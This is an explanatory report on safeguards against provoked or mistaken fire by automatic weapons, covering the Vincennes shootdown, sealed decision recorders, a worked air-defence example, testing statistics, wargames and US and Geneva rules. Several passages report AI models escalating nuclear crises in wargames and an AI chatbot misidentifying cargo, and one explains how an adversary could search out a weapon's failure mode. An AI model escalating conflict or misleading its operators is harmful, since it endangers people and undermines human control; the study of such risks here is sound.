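The misidentification began about three minutes after take-off. An operator saw the F-14 code once and told the others, and a colleague labelled the airliner "F-14" on the large screens. The tapes showed that the first operator had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. As the airliner moved away, the equipment that read the codes stayed pointed at the airport, where a military aircraft on the ground may have answered. Unusual atmospheric conditions that day could have carried its signal to the ship.

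One officer announced that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to acknowledge it. The crew sent repeated radio warnings, but the airliner's pilot was probably not listening to the emergency frequencies.

Reports of the aircraft's height were correct until it was about 15 miles away. Then a petty officer began calling out that it was descending, although his own screen should have shown it climbing. The air-warfare officer did not check the figures on his own console before passing this on to the captain, Rogers, whose large screens could not display height. Rogers decided to fire about 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

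Several crew members remembered a height of 7,800 feet. The tapes suggest that one of them got the number from the aircraft's fall, when it passed through that height 33 seconds after the missile hit. Without the recordings, an investigator might reasonably have believed the crew members because they agreed with one another.

The tapes also could not show what the captain and his two main advisers had done at their consoles. Investigators could reconstruct many operators' button presses, but the system that ran the commanders' displays kept no data they could extract. No other ship had tapes, though the crew of the frigate USS Sides confirmed the aircraft's civilian code and climb. The captain of the Sides had judged the aircraft to be an airliner but did not say so because he assumed the Vincennes had better information, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*.

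Fogarty never fully explained the reports of a descent. He thought the petty officer might have distorted the data under stress to fit an expected attack, or confused range with height. The Naval History and Heritage Command instead traces the reports to the ship's computer, which had first labelled the airliner 4474, then switched to 4131, the number the Sides was using, and reassigned 4474 to a distant US Navy jet. When Rogers asked about 4474, someone replied that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

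An entry in Fogarty's timeline fits this account. About two minutes before the missiles hit, an operator selected track 4474 for five seconds, when it was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. The entry gives only one height, so it does not show a descent, but it shows that the old label was in use for another object. A recorder should therefore give each object its own permanent number and log every change of label. It should also record the crew's voices, since much of what is known about who said what that morning comes from memory.

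Even with good data, senior officers disagreed about how much the error mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted in his endorsement of Fogarty's report that it would have changed the decision.

### Sealed records of human decisions

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed using sealed records to police a ban on autonomous weapons. They thought it virtually impossible to prove that a weapon's software contains no autonomous mode, and armies would not let inspectors read the code anyway. Inspectors would instead check after an attack whether a person had ordered it.

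The control station would record video of the operator's hands on the controls, what the operator saw, the commands given, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. The state would keep this record. A "glass box", whose design everyone could examine, would store only a digital fingerprint of the record and the time of the order to fire. A similar box on the weapon would record the shot and receive the control station's fingerprint over the radio link. Inspectors would collect the fingerprints regularly. If they suspected that a weapon had attacked on its own, they could ask for the full record, compare it with the fingerprint, and check whether the order came before the shot.

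Comparing the times requires accurate clocks. If a person gave the order 0.3 seconds before the shot but the control station's clock was half a second fast, the order would appear to have come 0.2 seconds after the shot. The times recorded beside the fingerprints would also reveal when and how often a unit had fired if the collection were stolen, although the fingerprints themselves would be gibberish, as Gubrud and Altmann wrote. Sending a fingerprint every minute, whether or not anything had happened, would hide this.

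In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) added that states would hand over records months after an attack, when they no longer mattered to the fighting, and inspectors would choose cases at random or when they had doubts. A weapon that destroys itself in its attack would first send its data to the control station. Altmann expected the extra cost to be negligible, because armies already record remotely controlled attacks. Rivals could start without a treaty by depositing fingerprints with an intermediary they both trust. Altmann acknowledged that nobody had yet systematically studied how a state might cheat, or how to include automatic close-in defences.

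A record of human approval is less useful against provocation than against secret autonomy. An operator deceived by a false signal still gives a valid order, and the sealed record will confirm it. If a weapon intercepts missiles automatically, there may be no order to record. The boxes that store these records could also hold fingerprints of the sensor data and the safeguards' settings, which would reveal more about a provoked shot.

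In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025) suggested that investigators could, without the owner's cooperation, examine crashed drones for flight logs, video and the origin of their parts. For example, a drone that could not receive commands had probably acted on its own. Kallenborn cautioned that military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves. A drone's origin also does not show who launched it, as with the Shahed-type drones that hit Nakhchivan.

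### Two attribution inquiries

The two best-known attribution disputes show how long it takes to combine this kind of evidence and how little it may persuade, although neither involved an automatic weapon.

On 17 July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people aboard. The Dutch Safety Board published its findings 15 months later. It had matched fragments from the wreckage and the crew's bodies to the warhead of a Buk, a Russian-made air-defence missile, and used the last sounds on the cockpit recorder to help locate the explosion. Criminal investigators from five countries then traced the launcher with intercepted telephone calls, photographs and videos. They named the launch site in 2016 and the Russian brigade that owned the launcher in 2018. A Dutch court convicted three men in their absence in November 2022, more than eight years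 after the attack.

Russia rejected the findings. It had given the Safety Board a video of a radar display and said it had not kept the raw data. In 2016 it produced raw data after all, and claimed that this ruled out the launch site the investigators had identified. If Russia had filed a digital fingerprint of the data in July 2014, the investigators could at least have checked whether the file had changed since then.

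The South Korean corvette Cheonan sank near the disputed sea border with North Korea on 26 March 2010, and 46 sailors died. An investigation led by South Korea, with experts from the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden, took 55 days to conclude that a North Korean torpedo was responsible. It relied on damage to the hull, seismic and sound recordings, and torpedo parts that a trawler had dredged up five days before the announcement. Intelligence officials added that small North Korean submarines had left port shortly before the attack.

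North Korea denied responsibility and asked to send its own inspectors, but the South refused. Russia sent experts but never published their findings, and China did not endorse the South's conclusion. In July the UN Security Council condemned the attack without naming an attacker.

Better records might have answered some technical objections in both cases, but they probably would not have persuaded the accused governments or their partners, which had reasons to reject the conclusions whatever the evidence. Critics could also point out that a party to the dispute had collected or analysed some of the evidence, and that some of the intelligence remained secret. A government with sealed records should therefore aim to convince undecided countries, and it has to be able to wait while they decide. South Korea did not strike back after the Cheonan sank, and it cut off most trade with the North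 only after the investigators had reported.

### Costs of keeping records

Raw radar data could reveal how far away a radar can detect a small missile and which kinds of jamming work against it. An enemy who captured a recorder could also learn the weapon's rules and thresholds and use them to design a better provocation. Encryption can prevent much of this. The recorder would encrypt each entry with a public key, and the private key needed to decrypt it would stay at headquarters, so neither the weapon's crew nor its captors could read the entries.

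A record can also be used as evidence against the crew who made it, so crews who fear prosecution may switch the recorder off or hesitate over a shot they should take. Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action over the Vincennes, but a court or a victim's family might judge the same tapes differently. Civil aviation separates safety investigations from those that assign blame, and armed forces could do the same. If a weapon could not fire whenever its recorder failed, an attacker would have another way to disable it. For interception, it seems better to let the weapon fire and log the fault, but a counterstrike can wait for a working recorder.

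### Deterrence and early disclosure

Gubrud and Altmann argued in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that proof after the fact should be enough to deter states from using banned weapons. This is plausible for a state that has signed a treaty and expects inspectors. A provocateur has less to fear from the target's recorder, because a log of what a radar received seldom identifies who sent the signal. The log could still show that the signal was false, which would hurt a rival that needed a believable pretext for war. A third party that only wanted the fighting to start might not care what investigators found a year later.

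When an adversary tries to provoke an overreaction, a recorder mainly influences the defender, because an accurate log would mostly document how excessive the defender's response was. A commander who expects others to read that log has a reason to limit the response.

Records are most likely to prevent a war if the owner releases some of them within minutes or hours. The Vincennes' tapes had to travel to a laboratory in Virginia, and the first results came five days after the shootdown. By then, Crowe had told the public that the aircraft was diving, flying at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its normal air corridor. The investigation contradicted all three claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The speed and the dive resemble the crew's report, which gave a speed of 445 knots (about 512 miles an hour). Early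 statements should therefore use recorded values, not the crew's recollections, and should not assign fault.

A government can release part of a record without exposing the rest if the recorder stores the fingerprints in a Merkle tree. The recorder fingerprints each item, combines the fingerprints in pairs, fingerprints each pair, and repeats this until one fingerprint remains. If the government has already lodged that final fingerprint elsewhere, it can later publish one item out of 1,024 and prove that it belongs to the sealed record by publishing ten other fingerprints with it. The recorder must attach a random number to each item before fingerprinting it, or an enemy could discover a secret setting by trying every possible value.

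Suppose a ship fires at a phantom missile near a rival's coast. Its government could quickly publish the time, the interceptor's path, the supposed missile's approximate track, and whether a second sensor had confirmed it. The recorder would have to store that approximate track alongside the exact one, because a track that officials rounded off later would not match the sealed fingerprint. The rival could then check its own radar records. If those showed only the interceptor, both governments would have reason to suspect a malfunction or a third party before either ordered a counterstrike.

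The provocateur would also read the disclosure and might learn which part of the deception had worked. A government could mislead others by publishing only the items that supported its case. Rivals could reduce that risk by agreeing in peacetime on a short list of items each would release after any automatic shot near the other's forces.

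## Combining and testing the safeguards

A safeguard that works well alone may cause trouble when combined with others, so a designer has to examine the whole system. The example here is an invented air-defence battery 10 kilometres inside a country's border, next to the town it protects. The air-defence battery calculates launch points and sends them over a data link to the officers in charge of a rocket battery. The rocket battery can strike those points in the neighbouring country, but the data link cannot fire the rockets.

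| Safeguard | Air-defence battery | Rocket battery |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic fire | Only at objects whose path and speed rule out a crew | Never |
| Corroboration | Radar and infrared camera must agree; in fog, radar alone is enough at the last useful moment, for uncrewed objects only | Radar, camera and a source outside the air-defence network |
| Hold-fire window | Until the camera has had 3 seconds to check | Five minutes after the second approval |
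| Geofence | Must hit the target at least 1 km inside its own border | No target within 500 metres of a home |
| Human confirmation | One operator for anything that may have a crew; hold if nobody answers | Two officers in different headquarters, at least 95% sure who attacked; hold if either does not answer |
| Circuit breaker | Alerts the regional commander after 30 shots in ten minutes, but interception continues | Only the defence minister can approve a fourth rocket in an hour, or a reply above 0.6 times the fire received that day |
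| Abort | An operator can destroy an interceptor in flight | Either officer can cancel before launch, but nobody can recall a rocket |
| Recorder | A fault does not stop interception | A fault stops the rockets |

As in the earlier examples, the interceptors fly at 1 kilometre per second and must hit their targets at least 2 kilometres from the battery. The geofence also requires them to hit within 9 kilometres of the battery, so the battery cannot launch as soon as it detects something. The next table gives the launch times in seconds after detection.

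| Threat | Speed (km/s) | Detected at (km) | Earliest launch | Latest launch that leaves a second shot | Last useful launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket | 0.6 | 25 | 18 s | 25 s | 36 s |
| Cruise missile | 0.3 | 25 | 44 s | 66 s | 75 s |
| Slow drone | 0.05 | 15 | 111 s | 251 s | 258 s |

### Case 1: a false track from one sensor

At 0:00 the radar falsely shows a rocket 25 kilometres away, heading for the town. By 0:03 the camera, which has a clear view, shows an empty sky, so the battery holds fire and alerts its crew. The last useful moment to launch an interceptor passes at 0:36. A minute later the crew telephones the town and learns that nothing has landed. By then the rocket battery's officers have received a launch point for the supposed rocket, but the system will not accept an approval to fire unless the camera also shows a rocket.

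Corroboration stops this provocation with no drawback on the night, but it would let more real rockets through. If the camera misses 5 per cent of them in clear weather, five in every 100 would fall on the town without the battery firing. In fog, the battery would have wasted an interceptor on the false track and had time for only one shot at a real rocket. At the 70 per cent hit rate used earlier, 30 rockets in 100 would get through with one shot, instead of 9 with two.

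### Case 2: a third party's drone

At 0:00 the radar detects a slow drone 5 kilometres beyond the border. The camera confirms by 0:03 that something is there. An operator reads the alarm, telephones the nearest airport and approves the shot at 0:58. The battery launches at 1:51 and destroys the drone at 2:00, a kilometre inside the border. The operator's check does not delay the launch, because the geofence would have prevented it until 1:51 anyway.

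A border camera has filmed a truck launching the drone from a farm in the neighbouring country. By minute 4, one officer has approved a strike on the truck. The second officer, in another headquarters, calls the neighbour, which denies responsibility and offers at minute 20 to let inspectors visit the farm. As in the earlier example, that offer lowers the second officer's confidence that the neighbour was responsible from 90 to 69 per cent, so the officer refuses to approve the strike.

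Nothing gets through, but the truck escapes, which would matter if the neighbour had sent the drone after all. If the second officer had also approved, the breaker would have passed the decision to the minister, because even one rocket exceeds 0.6 times one drone. But the minister might well have relied on the same two officers' account.

### Case 3: a small attack as bait

The neighbour's army fires one rocket from a village, hoping that return fire will kill villagers. The camera confirms the rocket by 0:03, and the battery automatically launches an interceptor at 0:18, but it misses. The battery fires again at 0:32 and destroys the rocket about four seconds later.

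The officers are almost certain who fired, because they have the launch point and an intercepted order. Confirming the sender therefore does not prevent a strike, but the geofence does, because there are homes within 500 metres of the launcher. The government protests and publishes the rocket's track.

The launcher survives, so the neighbour can fire again. If it fires one rocket a night for ten nights, about one will hit the town on average (10 × 0.09). The breaker counts each day separately, so the officers could never reply to such a campaign on their own authority. The minister has to decide when to treat a series of small attacks as a large one.

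### Case 4: a mixed saturation raid

The battery has 80 interceptors and two operators, who take 10 seconds over each decision and deal with the fastest threats first.

| Time | Events |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | Forty drones appear, and the operators start approving shots |
| 2:00 | Twelve cruise missiles appear; the operators have approved 24 drones and switch to the missiles |
| 3:00 | The operators finish the missiles and return to the drones; ten rockets appear, and the battery will fire at them automatically |
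| 4:18 | The last useful moment to fire at the drones passes, with 38 approved |
| 4:20 | The operators approve the last two drones, two seconds too late |
| 10:00 | The rocket battery destroys three of the five trucks that fired the rockets, and its breaker trips |
| 18:00 | The other two trucks have reloaded and fire four more rockets |

The officers can approve strikes within minutes because the scale of the raid is evidence that a third party didn't stage it. A third party might smuggle one drone onto a farm, but is very unlikely to smuggle in 62 weapons and five trucks.

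Two drones get through because nobody approved the shots in time. Of the other 60 weapons, five to six get through on average, even with a second shot after each miss. The battery uses about 78 interceptors. If two interceptors are left for the final four rockets, two or three of those rockets will also land, so about ten of the 66 weapons reach the town.

The safeguards account for four or five of those hits. The operators' checks account for nearly two, and the breaker accounts for two or three if more rockets would have destroyed the last two trucks before they reloaded. Group approval would have saved the two drones. The minister could have authorised a fourth and fifth rocket if the system had sent a warning after the second.

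### How safeguards interfere

Delays that follow one another add up, while only the longest counts among delays that run at the same time. If the crew's own work takes *w* seconds and the checks that must follow one another take *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, the design fits when

*w* + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … ≤ *t*₂

where *t*₂ is the latest launch that leaves a second shot. For one cruise missile, 15 seconds of crew work, 3 for the camera and 10 for the operator make 28, well within the 66 available. Adding a 20-second telephone call and then a 20-second check by another officer makes 68, which is too long. If the call and the second check happen together, the total is 48.

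The designer should use slow times rather than averages in this sum. If each of four steps meets its limit 95 per cent of the time, all four meet their limits only 81 per cent of the time (0.95⁴).

An operator's confirmation is not a separate protection from corroboration if the operator sees only the radar and camera tracks that triggered the request. A close call suggests how a person can act on a machine's mistake. Ruberry (2026), in *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*, summarised a CNN report that the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East in spring 2026 after an AI chatbot misidentified materials on board. A source told CNN that it "almost started a war". Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, used the incident to argue that a human in the loop offers limited protection.

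A circuit breaker can also disable other safeguards. Suppose it shuts down the fire-control computer but still lets crews fire by hand. If the geofence and the recorder run on that computer, they stop too, and the crew can fire across the border without the weapon recording it. The geofence and recorder therefore need their own power and processors.

The invented design has eight safeguards, which form 28 pairs. If each safeguard can be either working or broken, there are 256 combinations. A simulator could run the four cases through all of them overnight. The designer would first look for single faults that disable two safeguards, such as a failed clock that stops both the hold-fire window and the recorder.

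### What tests can prove

Suppose engineers run 300 independent trials with harmless objects and the battery never fires. If its true rate of wrongful shots were 1 per cent, it would pass all 300 trials about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The test shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. At that rate, a battery that encountered 500 harmless objects a year would shoot at about five of them.

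If a system completes *n* trials without a wrongful shot, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its rate of wrongful fire is roughly 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 trials without a wrongful shot. A single wrongful shot in 300 trials would raise the limit from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

The trials also have to be independent. Replaying ten recorded flights 30 times each gives 300 results but may provide little more information than ten trials, for which the limit is 26 per cent. A battery that never fired would also pass, so the engineers need to test it against a matching set of real targets and count the attacks it misses.

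Even 30,000 trials measure performance only under the conditions tested. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) warns that weapons using modern AI can perform much worse outside familiar conditions. A program might train on many landscapes, but its performance in the tropics may get worse if engineers test and adjust it only in temperate Europe. The paper also describes a hypothetical border weapon that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. Tests with aircraft, birds and weather would not reveal that fault.

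A very low failure rate in random trials gives little protection against an opponent who is looking for the failure. Suppose the battery would fire wrongly in one of 100,000 possible situations. Three hundred random trials would have a 0.3 per cent chance of including that situation. But if an opponent could tell after each attempt which half of the remaining situations contained the fault, 17 attempts would be enough to find it, because 2¹⁷ is more than 100,000. Real searches are rarely that efficient.

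In adversarial testing, a friendly team carries out that search before an enemy does. The team should know the weapon's rules and settings, since a spy might learn them, and should not report to the people who built it. It would try to cause one wrongful shot in a simulator or on a closed range. After engineers fix a fault, the team should look for related ones, because the fix may cover only the example it found. The useful results are how long the team needed and which safeguards it had to defeat. Finding nothing in six weeks is encouraging, but that result can't be converted into a failure rate.

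People who can play a skilled adversary are scarce. George Mason University's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report on a NATO wargame set in the Arctic, notes that teams of human experts are expensive, hard to expand and limited by their own biases. The game tested whether AI could play the adversary instead. An AI team could try far more variations than a human one, but it might share blind spots with the AI in the weapon.

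### What wargames add

In a wargame, people or programs make decisions in an invented conflict. It can show what officers do after a provoked shot, which testing the weapon alone cannot.

The best-known early example is *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), from the American policy institute RAND. It describes a game in which AI and autonomous systems took part in a conflict, and the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve. This is a problem for any design that relaxes its rules under threat, because a rival may mistake a defensive change of mode for preparation to attack.

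*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a later game in which 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advised an American president during a crisis with China near Taiwan. The teams first set rules for a new AI weapon. To test specific causes, the researchers randomly varied how accurate the weapon was and how well its crew had trained. In the second move, the president used the weapon whatever the team had advised, and it misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia.

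China's attitude after the misfire had a significant effect on the teams' choices, but accuracy and training did not. With only 48 teams, the game could have missed a modest effect. Still, it gives a designer reason to doubt that poor test results alone will make officers use a weapon more cautiously. Teams that acted aggressively in the first move did so again 94 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent of teams that began by trying to calm the crisis.

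Stanford's Hoover Institution ran a version in autumn 2025 with the players on the Chinese side. Keating (2026), in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, describes taking part. A naval commander asked for permission to switch on an AI system that could coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the area and had been 95 per cent accurate in tests. Every group of players kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became. The system still opened fire on an American ship, because that event was written into the game's script.

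The game therefore shows that these players were reluctant to give up control and how they reacted when control failed, but it can't be used to estimate how often such a safeguard would fail. The players could also have asked what "95 per cent accurate" meant. If it meant one mistake in 20 identifications, the system would have a 64 per cent chance of making at least one mistake when identifying 20 ships.

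In other recent games, AI models play the leaders. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 nuclear crises between three models. The game occasionally replaced a player's move with a more escalatory one, and only that player knew it was an accident. This happened at least once in 86 per cent of games, and opponents could not tell the accidents from deliberate moves. A government facing a provoked shot would have the same difficulty telling whether it was deliberate. GPT-5.2 was passive in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it was about to lose at a deadline. Payne noted that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

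Small changes to a game can reverse its result. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The players found ways to avoid war, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told the side with the extra weapons to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and could not say why their results differed from Payne's. They also warned that games push human players towards action more than real life does.

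*Position* (Matlin, 2026) sensibly argues that games using language models can expose failures, but that a good result is not enough to show that a system is safe. The same is true of games with people. If five of 20 crews approved a strike on the truck in case 2, the true share among similar crews could be from about 9 to 49 per cent. That range is too wide to predict a war, but five approvals are ample reason to change the procedure.

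The most useful game for the hypothetical battery would put its actual officers through the four cases without telling them which one they faced. It would also reveal practical faults, such as a hotline that nobody answers at night.

### Signs that a safeguard exists only on paper

An inspector can look for most of these signs in logs and duty rosters, without seeing secret code.

- Crews override the safeguard routinely, and nobody reviews the reasons.
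- Officers approve requests faster than they could read them. If a request takes 5 seconds to read and the typical approval takes 2, nobody is checking.
- An approver has never refused a request, including false ones that trainers planted.
- Nobody has cut the link during an exercise to see whether the weapon really holds fire when it gets no answer.
- The second sensor has been out of order for weeks, but the battery's status has not changed.
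- The two officers who must agree sit in the same room or use the same display.
- Commanders renew "temporary" wartime settings every time they expire.
- The breaker's limit is higher than the number of rockets the battery can fire, or nobody on duty knows who may restart it.
- Nobody outside the unit has tried to reconstruct a shot from the recorder.
- The test report covers an older version of the software than the one in the weapon.
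- The time calculation still uses the speed of a drone that the opponent has replaced.

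## National rules, treaty proposals and agreements between rivals

An inspector who finds a broken second sensor or a two-second approval can do little unless a rule forbids it. Most existing rules are national, and the United States has published some of the most detailed.

### What the US directive requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, in force since January 2023, exempts supervised defensive weapons from review by senior officials but not from its design and testing rules.

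The directive requires an autonomous weapon to complete its engagement within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get new input from the operator before continuing. A munition sent to search one valley for 20 minutes would have to stop after 20 minutes or get new input, and if it had lost its communications link, it could only stop. But the directive sets no maximum time or area, so a commander who intends a nine-hour search of a whole province also complies.

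Tests must show that the weapon works against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Spoofing, jamming and decoys count as causes of failure. The armed service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the operating environment that call for more testing. If engineers modify an approved weapon and the expected enemy countermeasures have changed substantially, senior officials must review it again.

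The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives, which does not mean never firing. This is the trade-off between the two errors, but the directive lets each programme decide what is acceptable.

The directive covers false signals fairly well but not the other two kinds of provocation, because it defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that commanders did not intend as targets. If a commander authorises a weapon to strike any launcher that fires on a base, and a third party fires from a rival's territory, the weapon destroys the launcher as the commander intended. A design could therefore pass every test in the directive and still start a war with the wrong country. A disproportionate reply to bait also hits its intended targets, so it isn't an unintended engagement either.

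The directive does not cover cyber weapons, although automatic retaliation could escalate fastest in cyberspace. It also excludes software that is not part of a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. This change would help against provocation, because someone who fools the program advising an officer may not need to fool the weapon.

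The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews, but not the design and testing rules, in cases of urgent military need. Congress has legislated on notification of these waivers in a provision listed in AGORA as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. Officials are most likely to want a waiver in a crisis, when a provocateur is also most likely to act.

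### The order to revise it

The June memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. In late July, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) described the update as still to come. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so nobody outside the government can say what, if anything, has changed. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so some of the new guidance may stay secret.

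The memorandum could lead to looser or stricter rules. Its call for faster deployment worried Gallego, but it also requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness as keeping up performance under varied circumstances, including conditions the system was not designed for, and a provocation is often such a condition. Its definition of controllability is weaker because it requires the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which might come only after the first shot.

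Another clause requires that no company or adversary be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on. A remote shut-off held by the manufacturer would break that rule, so the military has to hold any abort command itself.

The Pentagon is preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command and wants it ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes its mission statement, which is about building uncrewed weapons quickly, cheaply and in large numbers. If the command is judged on those goals, someone outside it will need to insist on slower tests.

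### The Senate's proposal

Congress could put some safeguards into law, where a new directive could not remove them. Five senators introduced bills on military AI in May and June 2026. Just Security described the bills as among the first serious attempts in Congress at such safeguards. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee included a version in its draft of the annual defence bill (numbered S. 4784 in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*).

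According to Arms Control Today, the text would require that people be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene in its operation and stop it. The weapon must have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, give its controllers adequate data, and keep records of how it selected targets. The text would also write the directive's review process into law and bar autonomous systems from making nuclear launch decisions. But it encourages the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

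The Pentagon's operational test office would check that weapons work against adversaries who adapt. But the administration's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, which could leave it with too few staff to do the testing the rule requires.

The committee also wants a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could expose a provocateur who is still practising. Suppose 20 batteries each record two phantom tracks a year by chance, or about 0.8 a week in total. At that rate, six in one week would happen less than once a century. Each crew might see only one and dismiss it, but somebody reading the repository would notice the cluster. The repository needs a category for suspected provocation, because a crew whose weapon worked as designed may not report a failure.

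None of this was law by early December, when lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained that the House draft did not strengthen human oversight of autonomous weapons. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for robust safeguards in the final bill.

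### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the UN convention whose protocol limits scattered mines. An expert group has been drafting elements of a possible agreement. Its December 2025 draft called for limits on the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of engagements. It also covered ways to deactivate the weapon.

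Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot adequately predict, and on any that target people. It suggests limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, and to places without civilians. A weapon that met this standard would still need safeguards against provocation, because a predictable weapon is easier to provoke into firing.

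In September 2026 the group adopted a text by consensus, meaning that no participating government formally objected. In November the convention's members agreed to keep developing an instrument until 2028, but did not commit themselves to binding rules.

Supporters of a binding treaty, such as Austria, Brazil and Mexico, argue that laws written for human soldiers do not settle how much control a person must keep over a machine. Many also object on moral grounds to machines deciding to kill, and fear that autonomous weapons will spread to armed groups. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution calling for further talks. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and 15 countries abstained.

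The United States and Russia have argued that the existing laws of war are adequate. American officials add that autonomy could make attacks more precise and so spare civilians. India has called a binding treaty premature. The Congressional Research Service has also noted that some American defence leaders say the United States may have to develop autonomous weapons if its rivals do.

China has supported a ban, but only on a narrow class of weapons. One of the unacceptable features it lists is that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started, so almost any weapon with a working abort command would fall outside the ban.

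### What these rules leave out

The Geneva draft mainly applies the laws of war, which protect civilians and limit how armies fight but don't address whether a shot starts a war. If a weapon mistakes a false signal for an attack and sinks a rival's patrol boat, the shot may still satisfy every limit in the draft. The boat is a military target, and the weapon could have hit it within the permitted area and time, in a single engagement, with an operator able to deactivate the weapon.

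In the laws of war, "proportionality" means that expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. It does not require a reply to match the provocation, so an attack on an empty airfield passes the test even if the provocation was one small drone. The law on self-defence does limit the size of a reply, but it applies to governments, and neither the directive nor the Geneva draft makes that limit a requirement for weapons.

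| Safeguard | Directive 3000.09 | Senate text | Geneva draft, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corroboration | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Geofence | Must stay in the intended area | Through the review it would make law | Limits on area |
| Search timer | Must stay within the intended time | Through the same review | Limits on duration |
| Human confirmation | "Appropriate" human judgment | Supervision and means to intervene | Human judgement and control, in general terms |
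| Circuit breaker | No specific rule | No specific rule | Limits on the number of engagements |
| Abort | End the engagement or ask | Termination and manual control | Deactivation |
| Recorder | Auditable technology | Records of targeting data and logic | Not among its limits on use |
| Reply no larger than the attack | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Telling a rival about a mistaken shot | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |

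A government could fill the most dangerous gaps without waiting for a treaty by ruling that an attack of uncertain origin permits only interception, and that a counterstrike requires evidence from outside the network that raised the alarm. The gap in the last row is harder to fill because someone on the other side has to be willing to listen.

### Agreements between rivals

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed and harassed each other, and some collided. In 1972 the two governments signed an agreement on incidents at sea. It required ships to keep clear of each other and forbade them to simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. Each side would normally give three to five days' notice of dangerous activities at sea, and their officers would meet every year to go through complaints. The agreement banned no weapons, and it needed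 no inspectors because each captain could see how the other ship behaved.

In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in *AI and International Stability*. They also suggested marking such systems and keeping them out of certain areas. The ban on simulated attacks would be especially useful for automatic weapons, because an aircraft that dives at a ship to show off might meet a gun's conditions for firing, even though it may only annoy a captain.

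Other parts are harder to translate into software. It needs a fixed distance, such as 500 metres, where a captain could judge what "keeping clear" means in a crowded strait. A rival who knows that distance can stay just outside it all day, or push another vessel inside it.

Two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union deal with provocation more directly than the recent texts do. In 1971 the two countries promised to tell each other at once if their missile-warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. In 1989 they agreed to avoid harmful interference with each other's command networks, and provided for "special caution areas" where their forces would take extra care. Modern rivals could extend both ideas to air defences and drones. An early message that "our radar shows a missile from your coast, and we think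 it may be false" would give an innocent rival a chance to check.

Advance notice of exercises can also make an unannounced launch look more like an attack. Suppose nine out of ten unexpected launches are exercises and the tenth is an attack. If the rivals start announcing 90 per cent of their exercises, and attackers never announce, there will be only 0.9 unannounced exercises for every attack. The chance that an unannounced launch is an attack then rises from 10 to 53 per cent. If a clerk forgets to send a notice, or a third party stages a launch, the rival will look much guiltier than it would have before. A missing notice should prompt a telephone call, and should not count as evidence for a counterstrike until somebody has made the call.

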